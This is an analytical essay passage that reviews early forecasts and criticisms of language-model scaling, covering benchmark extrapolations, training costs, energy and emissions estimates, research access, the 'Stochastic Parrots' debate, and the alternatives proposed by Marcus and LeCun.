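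The largest GPT-2 had the best score in the study. It had trained on the same web pages as the small one but had about twelve times as many parameters. On five groups of tests, it scored near the maximum, even when Hu and colleagues inserted distracting phrases. So the small model had probably stopped improving because it was small. Kaplan and colleagues described this penalty for increasing text alone, and it is weak evidence about what happens when the model grows as well. By Linzen's conversion, the large GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text come to about 7 billion words, fewer than van Schijndel and colleagues thought an LSTM would need to match people on any of the constructions where it still fell short. This comparison is rough because the tests only partly overlap.

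A later study has the same limitation. Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, tested twelve small versions of RoBERTa trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words. More text steadily improved how well the models' internal vectors captured sentence structure. On Hu and colleagues' tests, however, one model trained on 100 million words scored 15 points higher than another trained on 100 million, and beat all three trained on a billion. Three models for each amount of text are too few to measure the benefit of more text when models that should be alike differ that much. All but the smallest models also had the same 125 million parameters.

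### A billion hours for HellaSwag

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues made a forecast about common sense in *HellaSwag* (2019). In their test, a model reads the start of a video caption or how-to article and picks the right continuation from four, three of which were written by a language model. They repeatedly trained BERT-Large to spot the machine-written endings and replaced the ones it caught, until they had endings that fooled BERT but looked silly to people. One wrong ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%, while guessing would score 25%.

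They then estimated how much computation it would take to match the human score through more computation alone. They converted the pretraining of existing models into hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics card of the time, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of those hours. Extending the line, they found that matching the human score would take 10^9 hours, or more than 100,000 years on one card, "unless algorithmic improvements are made". They expected such improvements, and suggested better architectures and pretraining objectives.

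Their test design probably made the trend line too shallow. They had selected incorrect endings that BERT-Large, the best model they tested, tended to misclassify, which artificially lowered its score. When they filtered some of the items with BERT-Base instead, BERT-Large scored 63%.

To compare the forecast with later models, the hours have to become operations. The card can do about 13.4 trillion operations a second at standard precision. If training uses a third of that, a billion hours comes to

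10^9 × 3,600 × 13.4 × 10^12 × 1/3 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations

Using the card's faster half-precision mode would roughly quadruple this.

GPT-3, trained with 3.1 × 10^23 operations, scored 79.3% when given a few examples in the prompt. The GPT-3 paper estimates that training BERT's large version took about 5 × 10^20 operations. A straight line from BERT's score to the forecast gives about 77% at GPT-3's level of computation. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3%. OpenAI has not published how much computation GPT-4 used, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 operations. The forecast was therefore very close for models that work from a prompt, though some of this must be luck because the comparison relies on so many rough conversions.

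Fine-tuned models reached the human score with far less compute. By 2022, researchers had fine-tuned a version of DeBERTa, Microsoft's successor to BERT, to match the human score of 95.6%. It had about 300 million parameters, similar to BERT's large version, and its pretraining took between 10^21 and 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the forecast. This is also the fairer comparison, because Zellers and colleagues had extrapolated from fine-tuned models. DeBERTa benefited from the sort of improvements their proviso allowed for, so it doesn't refute the forecast, but the figure of a billion hours was badly misleading without that proviso.

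Matching the human score doesn't prove that a model has human common sense, since an earlier model had scored well above chance when it saw only the endings. Zellers and colleagues had warned that future models might succeed by using surface patterns, and they planned to respond by building a harder test.

### Computation and error in 1,058 papers

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues made the broadest forecast in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They searched 1,058 papers for the amount of computation used to achieve results in image classification, object detection, question answering, named-entity recognition and translation.

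They started with a theoretical best case. Statistical error typically shrinks no faster than the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes at least four times the data. If the number of parameters has to grow along with the data, training needs 4 × 4 = 16 times the computation. In practice, published systems had needed much more:

| Task | Computation grows as 1/error to the power | Cost of halving the error |
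|---|---|---|
| Theoretical best case | 4 | 16 times |
| Question answering | 7.7 | about 200 times |
| Image classification | 9 to 14, depending on the measure | 500 to 16,000 times |
| Object detection, name recognition, translation | around 50 | about 10^15 times |

Put the same way, Kaplan and colleagues' law has a power of 20, since halving the loss takes a million times the computation. Loss and error rate are different measures, but the trend that encouraged OpenAI to build GPT-3 required a steeper increase in computation than the one that led Thompson and colleagues to expect trouble in image classification.

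They then extended each trend to lower error rates and added a price. These are some of the results, with computation converted to single operations:

| Test | Best error in 2020 | Target | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (images) | 11.5% | 5% | 10^28 | $100 billion |
| SQuAD (questions) | 4.6% | 2% | 10^24 | $10 million |
| SQuAD (questions) | 4.6% | 1% | 10^27 | $10 billion |
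| CoNLL 2003 (names) | 6.5% | 2% | 10^52 | $10^35 |

Thompson and colleagues, who did not expect anyone to pay these prices, used them to argue that progress along current lines was becoming unsustainable, and that researchers would have to make deep learning far more efficient or turn to other methods.

The projected costs depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. An exponential curve fitted about equally well but raised the cost of 5% error on ImageNet from $10^11 to $10^19. The data are also much weaker than those of Kaplan and colleagues, who trained comparable models and changed one thing at a time. Thompson and colleagues compared systems built by different people in different years, and computation explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet scores. They did try to separate out the effect of better methods, and estimated that three years of improvements in algorithms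 had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, better algorithms alone would take about 15 years to provide the 100,000-fold gain needed for 5% error on ImageNet.

By 2022, the best published error on ImageNet had fallen to about 9%. Researchers have since estimated that at least 6% of the test's labels are wrong, so a program that identified every picture correctly would miss both the 5% and 1% targets. A program could reach them only by reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes. The failure to reach them therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress stalled as Thompson and colleagues predicted.

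Some of the language targets have a similar problem, so missing them is weak evidence about computation. People agree with SQuAD's reference answers only about 91% of the time, by the usual measure of overlapping words, so a model with a 1% error rate would have to match those answers far better than people do. In translation, the usual score counts the phrases a program's translation shares with a reference translation. A sentence can have many good translations, so even an excellent translator would not get near the 10% error that Thompson and colleagues set as a target.

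### The curves, the methods and the budgets

The three forecasts went wrong in different ways. The HellaSwag forecast was fairly accurate for prompted models, and its main weakness was that it left out better methods, as its makers had said. The grammar forecast extended unstable curves too far and relied on small networks that larger Transformers soon replaced. Thompson and colleagues allowed for better methods but chose several targets that no amount of computation could reach.

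All three groups also presented quantities as obviously out of reach when some were not. Developers train large models on many graphics cards at once, so a job that would take one card a hundred thousand years can be feasible. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip released in 2020, can do about 312 trillion operations a second at the precision used for training. If 10,000 of them worked at a third of that speed, they would finish the billion hours of work in about six months. Thompson and colleagues' estimate for 2% error on SQuAD was only about three times the computation OpenAI had just used for GPT-3.

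In 2019 it was still reasonable to doubt that anyone would spend so much, and Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, gave a similar warning about budgets that year. But the fitted curves contained no information about what companies would pay.

### A GPT-2 enthusiast's disappointment with GPT-3

Some sceptics accepted that the loss would keep falling but doubted that this would make models much more capable. One was nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who admired GPT-2 and had used it to build a Tumblr bot. In May 2020, he called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and its paper a disappointment. He objected that OpenAI had concentrated on benchmark scores and hardly examined results he found more interesting, such as GPT-3's use of invented words.

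In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist pointed out that few-shot scores on many tasks, including several reading tests and ANLI, were "mostly flat by the 175B point". He saw no clear trend towards human scores on most tasks, and expected fine-tuning to remain the better method. The commenter dxu replied that some scores had stayed flat across the smaller models and then jumped at the largest, and that a bigger model might bring more jumps. Nostalgebraist thought these jumps were mostly noise.

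The graphs covered only eight model sizes, so they could support either view. One critic cited the word-sense test, where GPT-3's score stayed flat as model size increased. A commenter reported that better prompts had closed half the gap between GPT-3 and fine-tuned models on that test. The flat score was therefore partly due to OpenAI's prompt and was weak evidence of a limit on scaling.

In a later review of his own post, nostalgebraist stood by most of his criticisms. He still thought OpenAI had spent too much of the paper showing that a huge model could match BERT. But he withdrew his remark that it was about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable, because it is useful to know what happens at a larger scale even if the result is not very new. He also admitted he had misunderstood OpenAI's intentions. He had assumed nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and was surprised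 when the company started selling access to GPT-3 for that use.

He gave a fuller argument in *larger language models may disappoint you* (Nost, 2021), an essay from July 2021 which he published unfinished that November under a shorter name. He accepted three steps of the case for scaling: developers would keep lowering the loss, it might fall to its floor, and a model that reached the floor would have a large share of human abilities. He doubted a fourth step, that models would become more intelligent *fast enough* for any of this to matter. The abilities people cared about might depend on the last tiny fraction of the loss, and reaching it might take a hundred more tenfold increases in computation.

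Gwern was much more optimistic about the same trend. In a passage that nost quotes, he credited GPT-3's new abilities to its lower loss and asked what another 30% improvement would bring. By Kaplan and colleagues' law, a 30% fall in loss takes more than a thousand times the computation. We can't tell from the law which of them was right, because it predicts the loss, not the abilities that come with it.

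Nost's best evidence was that fine-tuned BERT, about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, roughly matched GPT-3's few-shot scores on most tasks. Either GPT-3 had abilities that its prompts did not bring out, or the extra parameters had added very little. He thought testers should train a model to display its abilities, much as researchers put food at the end of a maze to find out whether a mouse can solve it. When he published the essay, he added that a method of this kind had since made GPT-style models competitive with BERTs of similar size on SuperGLUE.

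He predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". He expected them to automate routine work with language, but not to be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. He also expected little from their abstract reasoning. By November 2021 he no longer endorsed everything in the essay. The Olympiad medals show that his prediction about reasoning was wrong, at least for models with extra training in reasoning.

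### The argument over pretraining since 2024

The dispute returned in November 2024, when news reports described smaller gains than expected from the next generation of large models. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference in December, he said that "pre-training as we know it will end", because computing power was still growing but there was only one internet to train on. In 2019, by contrast, he had expected "amazing things" from a larger GPT-2. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the news reports by posting that "there is no wall".

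In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far. The model had no special training in reasoning. It scored 62.5% on a set of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, it scored 36.7%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason. So more pretraining still brought large improvements, though training in reasoning brought a much larger one in mathematics. The comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, since OpenAI had also changed its methods between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

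In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, wrote that better pretraining had helped make the improvement over Gemini 2.5 as big as any the team had seen, and that he saw "no walls in sight". His account contradicts the idea of a general plateau, but he was describing his own company's product, and pretraining can improve through better text and methods as well as more computation.

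People still describe the relation between scale and loss much as they did in 2020. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, describes Kaplan and colleagues' exponents as showing diminishing returns, since each doubling of parameters or text lowers the loss by only a few percent. On the original curve, each equal reduction in loss takes more computation than the last, so a slowdown in visible progress would not show that the scaling law had failed.

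Outsiders cannot easily check whether the newest models still follow the curve, because the companies that train them rarely publish the models' losses or the computation used. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute, since they also reflect everything done to a model after pretraining.

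## The cost of training in money, energy and access

How far a developer can follow a scaling curve depends on its budget, which the curve doesn't show. In 2019 and 2020 critics raised three objections about the resources that training required. Some expected the next models to be too expensive for anyone to train. Others objected to the electricity use and carbon emissions, or to a field in which only a few rich companies could do the leading research. A company with unlimited money would solve the first problem but worsen the other two, so each objection needs its own evidence.

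### What Facebook thought it could afford

Jerome Pesenti, who led Facebook's work on AI, told a conference in July 2019 that the growing need for computation was keeping him up at night. According to VentureBeat (2019), he thought companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the limit of what they could afford to spend on one experiment. He cited an OpenAI analysis in which the computation behind the leading AI systems had grown tenfold a year since 2012. He still saw gains from more computation and expected companies to keep adding it, but more slowly, because nobody could sustain that pace.

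In a December interview with Wired, which Martin Ford quotes in his 2021 book *Rule of the Robots*, Pesenti said that a top experiment cost seven figures and that the cost was rising tenfold a year. He said it would not reach nine or ten figures, because "nobody can afford that", and that in many ways the field had already hit the wall. Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* treated the interview as a sign that AI in its current form was nearing its limits.

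Pesenti had made two forecasts. The first, that costs could not keep growing tenfold a year, was safe, because at that rate an experiment that cost $5 million in 2019 would have cost $5 trillion by 2025. The second, a ceiling at nine figures, was less safe because it was a guess about what companies would be willing to spend, though an informed one, since he ran one of the budgets in question.

Growth in training computation did slow down. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 64 times as much computation to train as GPT-3 and came out nearly three years later, which is a little over fourfold growth a year. But while GPT-3 stayed within the cost ceiling, later models exceeded it. Training GPT-3 took about 3.5 million hours on Nvidia's V100 graphics processors (GPUs), which at 2019 cloud prices of $0.74 to $2.48 an hour comes to between $2.6 million and $8.8 million. Asked in April 2023 whether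 GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, Sam Altman replied that it had cost more. A year later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that models then in training cost closer to a billion dollars. Neither published accounts, but both were likely to know the costs because they ran companies that trained such models.

Pesenti thought of an experiment as something a company pays for out of its research budget. Within months of his interview, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and from then on a large model could earn money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's revenue for the three months to September 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is nearly 900 times the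 smallest ten-figure sum, although it is not the price of an experiment, since the same machines also serve customers.

It is less clear that Anthropic can comfortably afford this. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so they make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the one before. It mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. But the loss is weak evidence that the business can't cover its computing, because Anthropic would have made a profit without $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Anyone arguing today that companies can't pay for the next model needs evidence that customers won't pay for it.

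### How Strubell and colleagues estimated emissions

Most of the argument about energy goes back to Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing). They ran several published models on their own GPUs for up to a day each and repeatedly measured the power the machines drew. They then took the full training times from the original papers and applied two formulas:

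energy in kilowatt-hours = 1.58 × t × (p_c + p_r + g × p_g) / 1,000

emissions in pounds of CO₂ = 0.954 × energy

Here t is the training time in hours, p_c and p_r are the watts drawn by the main processors and the memory, p_g is the watts drawn by one GPU, and g is the number of GPUs. The factor 1.58 allows for cooling and other overheads, which added 58% to the computers' electricity use in an average data centre in 2018. The factor 0.954 is the average emission per kilowatt-hour on the American grid.

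Take the larger version of the original Transformer, a translation model with 213 million parameters. Its eight GPUs and the rest of the machine drew 1,515 watts for 84 hours:

1.58 × 84 × 1,515 / 1,000 ≈ 201 kilowatt-hours

0.954 × 201 ≈ 192 pounds

These are some of their results. The low end of each dollar range uses the cheapest cloud rates, for machines the provider can take back at any time, and the high end uses the ordinary hourly price.

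| What they costed | Hours | Energy (kWh) | CO₂ (pounds) | Cloud price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, large version | 84 | 201 | 192 | $289 to $981 |
| BERT, base version | 79 | 1,507 | 1,438 | $3,751 to $12,571 |
| GPT-2 | 168 | no estimate | no estimate | $12,902 to $43,008 |
| Automated search for a better Transformer | 274,120 | 656,347 | 626,155 | $942,973 to $3,201,722 |

"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" put the emissions from one passenger's flight between New York and San Francisco at 1,984 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, and those from an average American car over its lifetime, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds. By these figures, training BERT emitted about three quarters as much as the flight, and the automated search for a model architecture emitted about as much as five cars.

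The search was a very unusual computation, in which a program written by Google researchers tried about 15,000 variations on the Transformer to find a more efficient design. Training the resulting design is a separate job that takes much less computation. Strubell and colleagues labelled the figure clearly, but many of their readers missed the label. VentureBeat, in its report on Pesenti's talk, wrote that training systems like GPT-2 can produce more emissions than five cars do over their lifetimes. Ford made the same five-car comparison for training "a very large deep learning system".

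Strubell and colleagues gave no emissions for GPT-2 because it ran on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, and Google had not published how much power they drew. Google later published an average of 283 watts per chip. Putting that figure into Strubell and colleagues' formulas, with the 32 chips they listed, gives roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours and 2,300 pounds of CO₂, a little more than the emissions from one passenger's flight and about 2% of a car's lifetime emissions.

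### The correction, and a model that did exceed five cars

The figure for the search was also much too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated it from Google's records. The search program had tested each variation on a smaller model, not at full size as Strubell and colleagues had assumed, which reduced the computation by a factor of 2.3. It had also fed the model an eighth as much text per training step. Together these differences cut the estimate by a factor of 18.7, from 284 metric tons to 15.2.

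Google's chips used less electricity for the work than the GPUs Strubell and colleagues had assumed, and its data centre wasted less on cooling. Accounting for both differences reduces the total to 3.2 tons, 1/88 of the original estimate. Only the factor of 18.7 corrects a mistake, because Strubell and colleagues had set out to estimate what the search would emit in an average American data centre, for which the correct figure is 15.2 tons.

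Patterson and colleagues had a reason to want a low estimate, since most of them worked at Google and some had run the search themselves. But they showed every step of the calculation, and Strubell suggested changes to their paper, including adding data on large models. They also accepted some of the blame, because the details needed for an accurate estimate were scattered across several sections of Google's original paper. One such search can serve many models. Using the improved design to train a single chatbot, Meena, saved 48.5 tons of emissions, about fifteen times what the search had produced.

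They then estimated the emissions of five large models:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Energy (MWh) | CO₂ and equivalents (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 | 86 | 47 |
| Meena | 2.6 | 232 | 96 |
| GShard-600B | 619 | 24 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 | 179 | 59 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 1,287 | 552 |

Training GPT-3 emitted 552 tons of carbon dioxide, almost twice the discredited figure of 284 tons and equal to the lifetime emissions of nearly ten cars by Strubell and colleagues' estimate. Journalists who claimed that training GPT-2 emitted as much as five cars were wrong by a factor of more than 200, but their claim was a better warning about scaling than its evidence justified, because GPT-3 exceeded the five-car figure a year later.

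The table also shows that a model's size is a poor guide to its energy use. GShard, a translation system, has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about a fiftieth of the energy to train, because it uses only 0.25% of its parameters for any one token. Patterson and colleagues found that emissions also depend on the data centre's location, varying five- to tenfold with the share of carbon-free electricity, even among one company's data centres in the same country.

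### Electricity for training and for answering questions

Training runs have since grown much larger than GPT-3's. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took 30.8 million hours on GPUs rated at 700 watts. That is up to 21,600 megawatt-hours before cooling, or about seventeen times GPT-3's total. Meta put the emissions at 8,930 tons based on the local grids, and at zero after counting its purchases of renewable energy. Patterson and colleagues had also distinguished gross from net emissions, but they credited Google only for clean power produced on the same grid in the same hour. Matching purchases over a whole year is a much looser test, because a company can run its machines on coal power at night and buy solar power from somewhere else.

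Answering users' questions takes more electricity than training does. Patterson and colleagues cited estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that it already made up 80% to 90% of machine-learning work in 2019. A single answer uses very little. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, counting cooling and idle machines. Altman had given 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query that June, without explaining how he calculated it. In July OpenAI said that users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day. If Altman's figure is right, ChatGPT was using 850 megawatt-hours a day, and every day and a half it used as much electricity as training GPT-3 had.

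These averages can understate energy use. Google's median covers short text questions, but a model working on a programming task for hours generates far more text than one answering a question. A median also leaves out the effect of a few very heavy users.

Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the "long-feared explosion" in the energy use of data centres had not happened. It had risen by only 6% since 2010, while computing capacity had grown by 550%. Energy use has since grown much faster. The International Energy Agency reported in April 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that the total had been growing by about 12% a year for five years. AI accounts for only part of this, but better chips and cooling no longer offset the growth in demand, as they nearly did in the 2010s.

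### Research without a large budget

Strubell and colleagues cared about access as much as carbon, but their best evidence on access got far less attention than the five-car comparison. Unlike the figure for Google's search, this evidence came from logs of their own work, on a grammar-analysis system that had won a prize in 2018. Training the finished model once would cost between $52 and $175 in the cloud. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs over six months, with about 60 GPUs running constantly, and the whole project would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000 at cloud prices.

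"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" (2019) warned that researchers with good ideas but no money would have to work on something else, and that funding would go to groups that already had it. It recommended that governments pay for shared computing centres for academics. Buying the GPUs for the project in its case study would have cost about $145,000, roughly half the ordinary price of renting them in the cloud, and other projects could have used the machines afterwards.

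Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, took up the same problem a month later from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. They divided research into "Red AI", which buys better results with massive computation, and "Green AI", which gets new results without raising the cost. They described the cost of a result R with a simple proportion:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

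The cost of a result is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments run to tune the system. The formula is useful mainly because it includes H, which researchers rarely reported. In the grammar project, H was 4,789.

Schwartz and colleagues looked at 60 papers from three leading conferences to find out what the field rewarded. At each conference, between 75% and 90% of the sampled papers aimed at higher accuracy. At the two more experimental conferences, only 10% and 20% offered a gain in efficiency. The imbalance is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample. The researchers wanted conferences to treat efficiency as a contribution in its own right, so that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could write a good paper. They still considered expensive research valuable and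 did not want to ban it.

Schwartz and colleagues' *Green AI* also asked researchers to publish the number of arithmetic operations behind each result. Emissions depend on the local power stations, and running time depends on the hardware, but the number of operations is the same wherever a model is trained. Publishing it would also let researchers plot accuracy against computation. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling graphs, published six months later, did almost exactly that, with loss in place of accuracy. OpenAI also published the number of operations for GPT-3, which Patterson and colleagues used to work out its energy use, but it published no such figure for GPT-4. A 2025 review, also called *Green AI*, still treats Schwartz and colleagues' definition of the term as standard, but the largest companies have been slower to adopt the practice than researchers were to adopt the term.

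### Published models and what researchers can do with them

Schwartz and colleagues praised the practice of releasing trained models because it saves others the cost of training them again. Google had released BERT, and OpenAI eventually released all of GPT-2, but OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters private.

Other companies have since published the parameters of much stronger models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and, in December 2024, V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, which is within the range for GPT-3 at 2019 prices, although V3 took about ten times as much computation. DeepSeek noted that this figure excluded its earlier research and experiments. In the project whose logs Strubell and colleagues analyzed, such work cost far more than training a single model.

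An academic can study a published model's internal vectors, fine-tune it and repeat someone else's experiment without a company's permission. But the largest published models don't fit on an academic's ordinary machine. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the $20,000 server that Strubell and colleagues recommended in 2019 had eight GPUs with a total of 88 gigabytes of memory. Strubell and colleagues also asked for shared computing, which the American government began to provide in January 2024 through a pilot of the National AI Research Resource.

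Published parameters can't show how a model would have turned out with different training text, because finding out requires training it again. Small experiments such as those in the BabyLM Challenge can answer some of these questions cheaply, but not those about abilities that need far more text. The objection about access was therefore right about pretraining large models, which universities still can't afford on their own budgets, but too pessimistic about research on existing models, where an undergraduate can now do much more than in 2019.

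### The four arguments of "Stochastic Parrots"

The best-known critique of scaling combined these worries about cost with several others. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. Bender and Koller had argued the year before that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* reports that the four authors submitted the paper in October 2020, and that Google fired Gebru nine days before its acceptance, after she refused to take her name off it. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and the dispute made the paper famous before most people could read it.

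Bender and colleagues first argued that the people whom climate change harms most benefit least from English language models. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to bear the environmental harm when nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They repeated the figure of 284 tons and described it as the emissions from training a Transformer with an architecture search, which added to the confusion with ordinary training. Their moral argument doesn't depend on that number, but its urgency does. Three tons is less than the five tons that, by their own figure, an average person emits in a year.

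The second argument was about data that nobody had examined. Even a huge collection of web text can be unrepresentative, because each step in making it favours some people over others. OpenAI chose GPT-2's web pages by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. T5's collection left out any page containing a word from a list of about 400, mostly about sex, which also removed pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for the problem of having a collection too large to describe afterwards. They proposed that developers gather only as much text as they can afford to document.

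The evidence supports the claim that size doesn't guarantee variety. The Reddit survey is weaker than it looks, however, because Reddit's users chose the links but mostly didn't write the pages behind them. A search of GPT-2's training text gave more direct evidence, finding 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from sections that Reddit had banned.

Their third argument was that researchers were putting their effort in the wrong place. About 26% of the papers they sampled from the main language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT. If models reach high scores through shortcuts, as Niven and Kao had found, then raising those scores doesn't show researchers how to build a machine that understands language. This work also took time away from smaller, documented collections in other languages.

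The paper's title comes from its last argument. Readers supply the coherence of a text themselves, as A did with the octopus's replies. In Bender and colleagues' view, a language model joins pieces of language it has seen according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They called it a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means that it picks its words partly at random. The danger is that people will trust fluent text for which nobody is accountable. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a program translated his "good morning" on Facebook into Hebrew as "attack them". They acknowledged that the phrase was too short to show much about large models in particular, but expected fluent translations of longer passages to hide such errors even better.

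### Is size the problem?

Yoav Goldberg, an Israeli researcher in language technology, agreed with most of *Stochastic Parrots* and recommended it. But in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) objected that none of the paper's concerns was really about size. Small models can also learn from bad data, produce insults and parrot their training text, and large models can be efficient, as GShard shows. Goldberg feared readers would conclude that small models were safe.

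Goldberg was right about energy and bias, but some other risks do grow with model size. The paper cites work in which larger models were more likely than small ones to give up personal information from their training text. The danger from fluency also grows with size. In OpenAI's own test, people could hardly tell news articles by the largest GPT-3 model from human ones. And the more text a developer collects, the smaller the share of it anyone can read. Goldberg answered a version of this last point in an update, writing that a large collection of good text would be hard to put together, but that there was no reason to think it worse than a small one.

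Goldberg also found the paper politically one-sided. He took it to mean that a good model should reflect the world as its authors thought it should be, whereas he thought a language model could equally well reflect how people do talk. A program trained on text without slurs can't recognise one in order to block it. Several readers replied beneath his post. One pointed out that most of the passages he had in mind begin with "if" and describe what could go wrong, so they don't prescribe what a model may learn. The same reader doubted that text from the web is a fair sample of how people talk. This is a good reply, because a model trained on that text would reproduce the habits of whoever writes most online.

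On the question of who benefits, Patterson and colleagues called the paper's concerns about bias legitimate but pointed to GShard, which translates 100 languages into English and improved most on those with the least text, such as Yoruba. Training it emitted 4.3 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. This answer works well for GShard but much less well for GPT-3, which emitted over a hundred times as much in training and learned from text that was 93% English.

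Bender and colleagues also predicted that even large corporations probably couldn't afford to retrain a large model often enough to keep up with changes in how people talk. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 within five months in 2026. It may not have trained each one from scratch, but cost evidently doesn't force companies to leave a model unchanged for years.

### Falling prices and rising totals

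The price of any particular ability has dropped very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about thirteenfold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. This 750-fold drop is well above the average, which would give only about 47-fold over 18 months.

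Falling prices have mostly resolved the worry that only the rich could afford to use large models. They don't help a university that wants to train a leading model, because a model is no longer leading by the time it becomes cheap. Total spending has also risen as prices fell. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, as Nolan reported, but customers used so much more that revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion.

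Climate change depends on total emissions, so using less energy per answer helps only if people don't ask for proportionately more answers. Patterson and colleagues noted in a footnote that cheaper training might likewise lead more people to train models, which might raise total energy use. They thought that was a better risk than continuing with inefficient models.

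## Whether later systems vindicated scaling or the critics' alternatives

Most critics in 2020 were writing about models that learned only by predicting text. Leading systems now also learn from people's preferences and from problems with checkable answers, and they can run other programs. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used models of this kind, made by Anthropic, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are spread out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step.

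The proof therefore doesn't refute someone who said in 2020 that text prediction alone could never do such a thing. It doesn't show that they were right either, because the additions may have mattered much less than the pretraining. Judging that requires knowing what the critics wanted instead and how much difference each addition made.

### Marcus's four steps

Marcus set out his alternative in February 2020, three months before GPT-3, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He wanted "robust" AI, which people could count on to apply what it knows in unfamiliar situations, and he thought it needed four things:

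- A hybrid design: neural networks combined with symbol manipulation, the rule-based handling of variables that ordinary software uses.
- Stored knowledge: a large collection of facts, many of them abstract and causal, built on frameworks for time, space and causality that the system has from the start.
- Reasoning: the system learns that all humans are mortal and applies this to Plato, instead of memorising that Plato was mortal.
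- Cognitive models: a record of the people and things in a situation, which the system updates as events unfold.

Marcus's argument for symbols starts from a simple task. A small neural network learns to copy binary numbers, but every number in its training set is even and so ends in 0. Given 1111, it returns 1110, because the last digit has always been 0. A person sees the rule f(x) = x and applies it to any number, as a line of code would. Making the network larger did not help. But this kind of network has separate parameters for each digit, and nothing in its design makes it treat the digits alike. A Transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text, so it is less prone to this fault. Marcus noted that such results depend heavily on how the problem is set up.

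Marcus pointed to hybrid systems that already worked. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves and played worse without the search. Google Search used BERT alongside a database of facts. He also praised Cyc, a decades-old project to write common sense down in formal logic. Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about who knew what in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after programmers had translated the plot into logic by hand. Marcus acknowledged that nobody knew how to make a program build such a representation from a text by itself, so his approach depended on solving a problem at least as hard as the one he accused others of avoiding.

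He predicted that robust AI would "necessarily" combine learning with symbol manipulation, and said that waiting for cognitive models to emerge from ever more text was like "waiting for a miracle".

### LeCun's case for learning from video

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, supported learning by prediction. In *Learning From Observation*, a short piece on his hopes for 2020, he praised BERT and its successors for holding the records on the main language benchmarks. He wanted to extend the approach to video by hiding some frames and having the machine fill them in.

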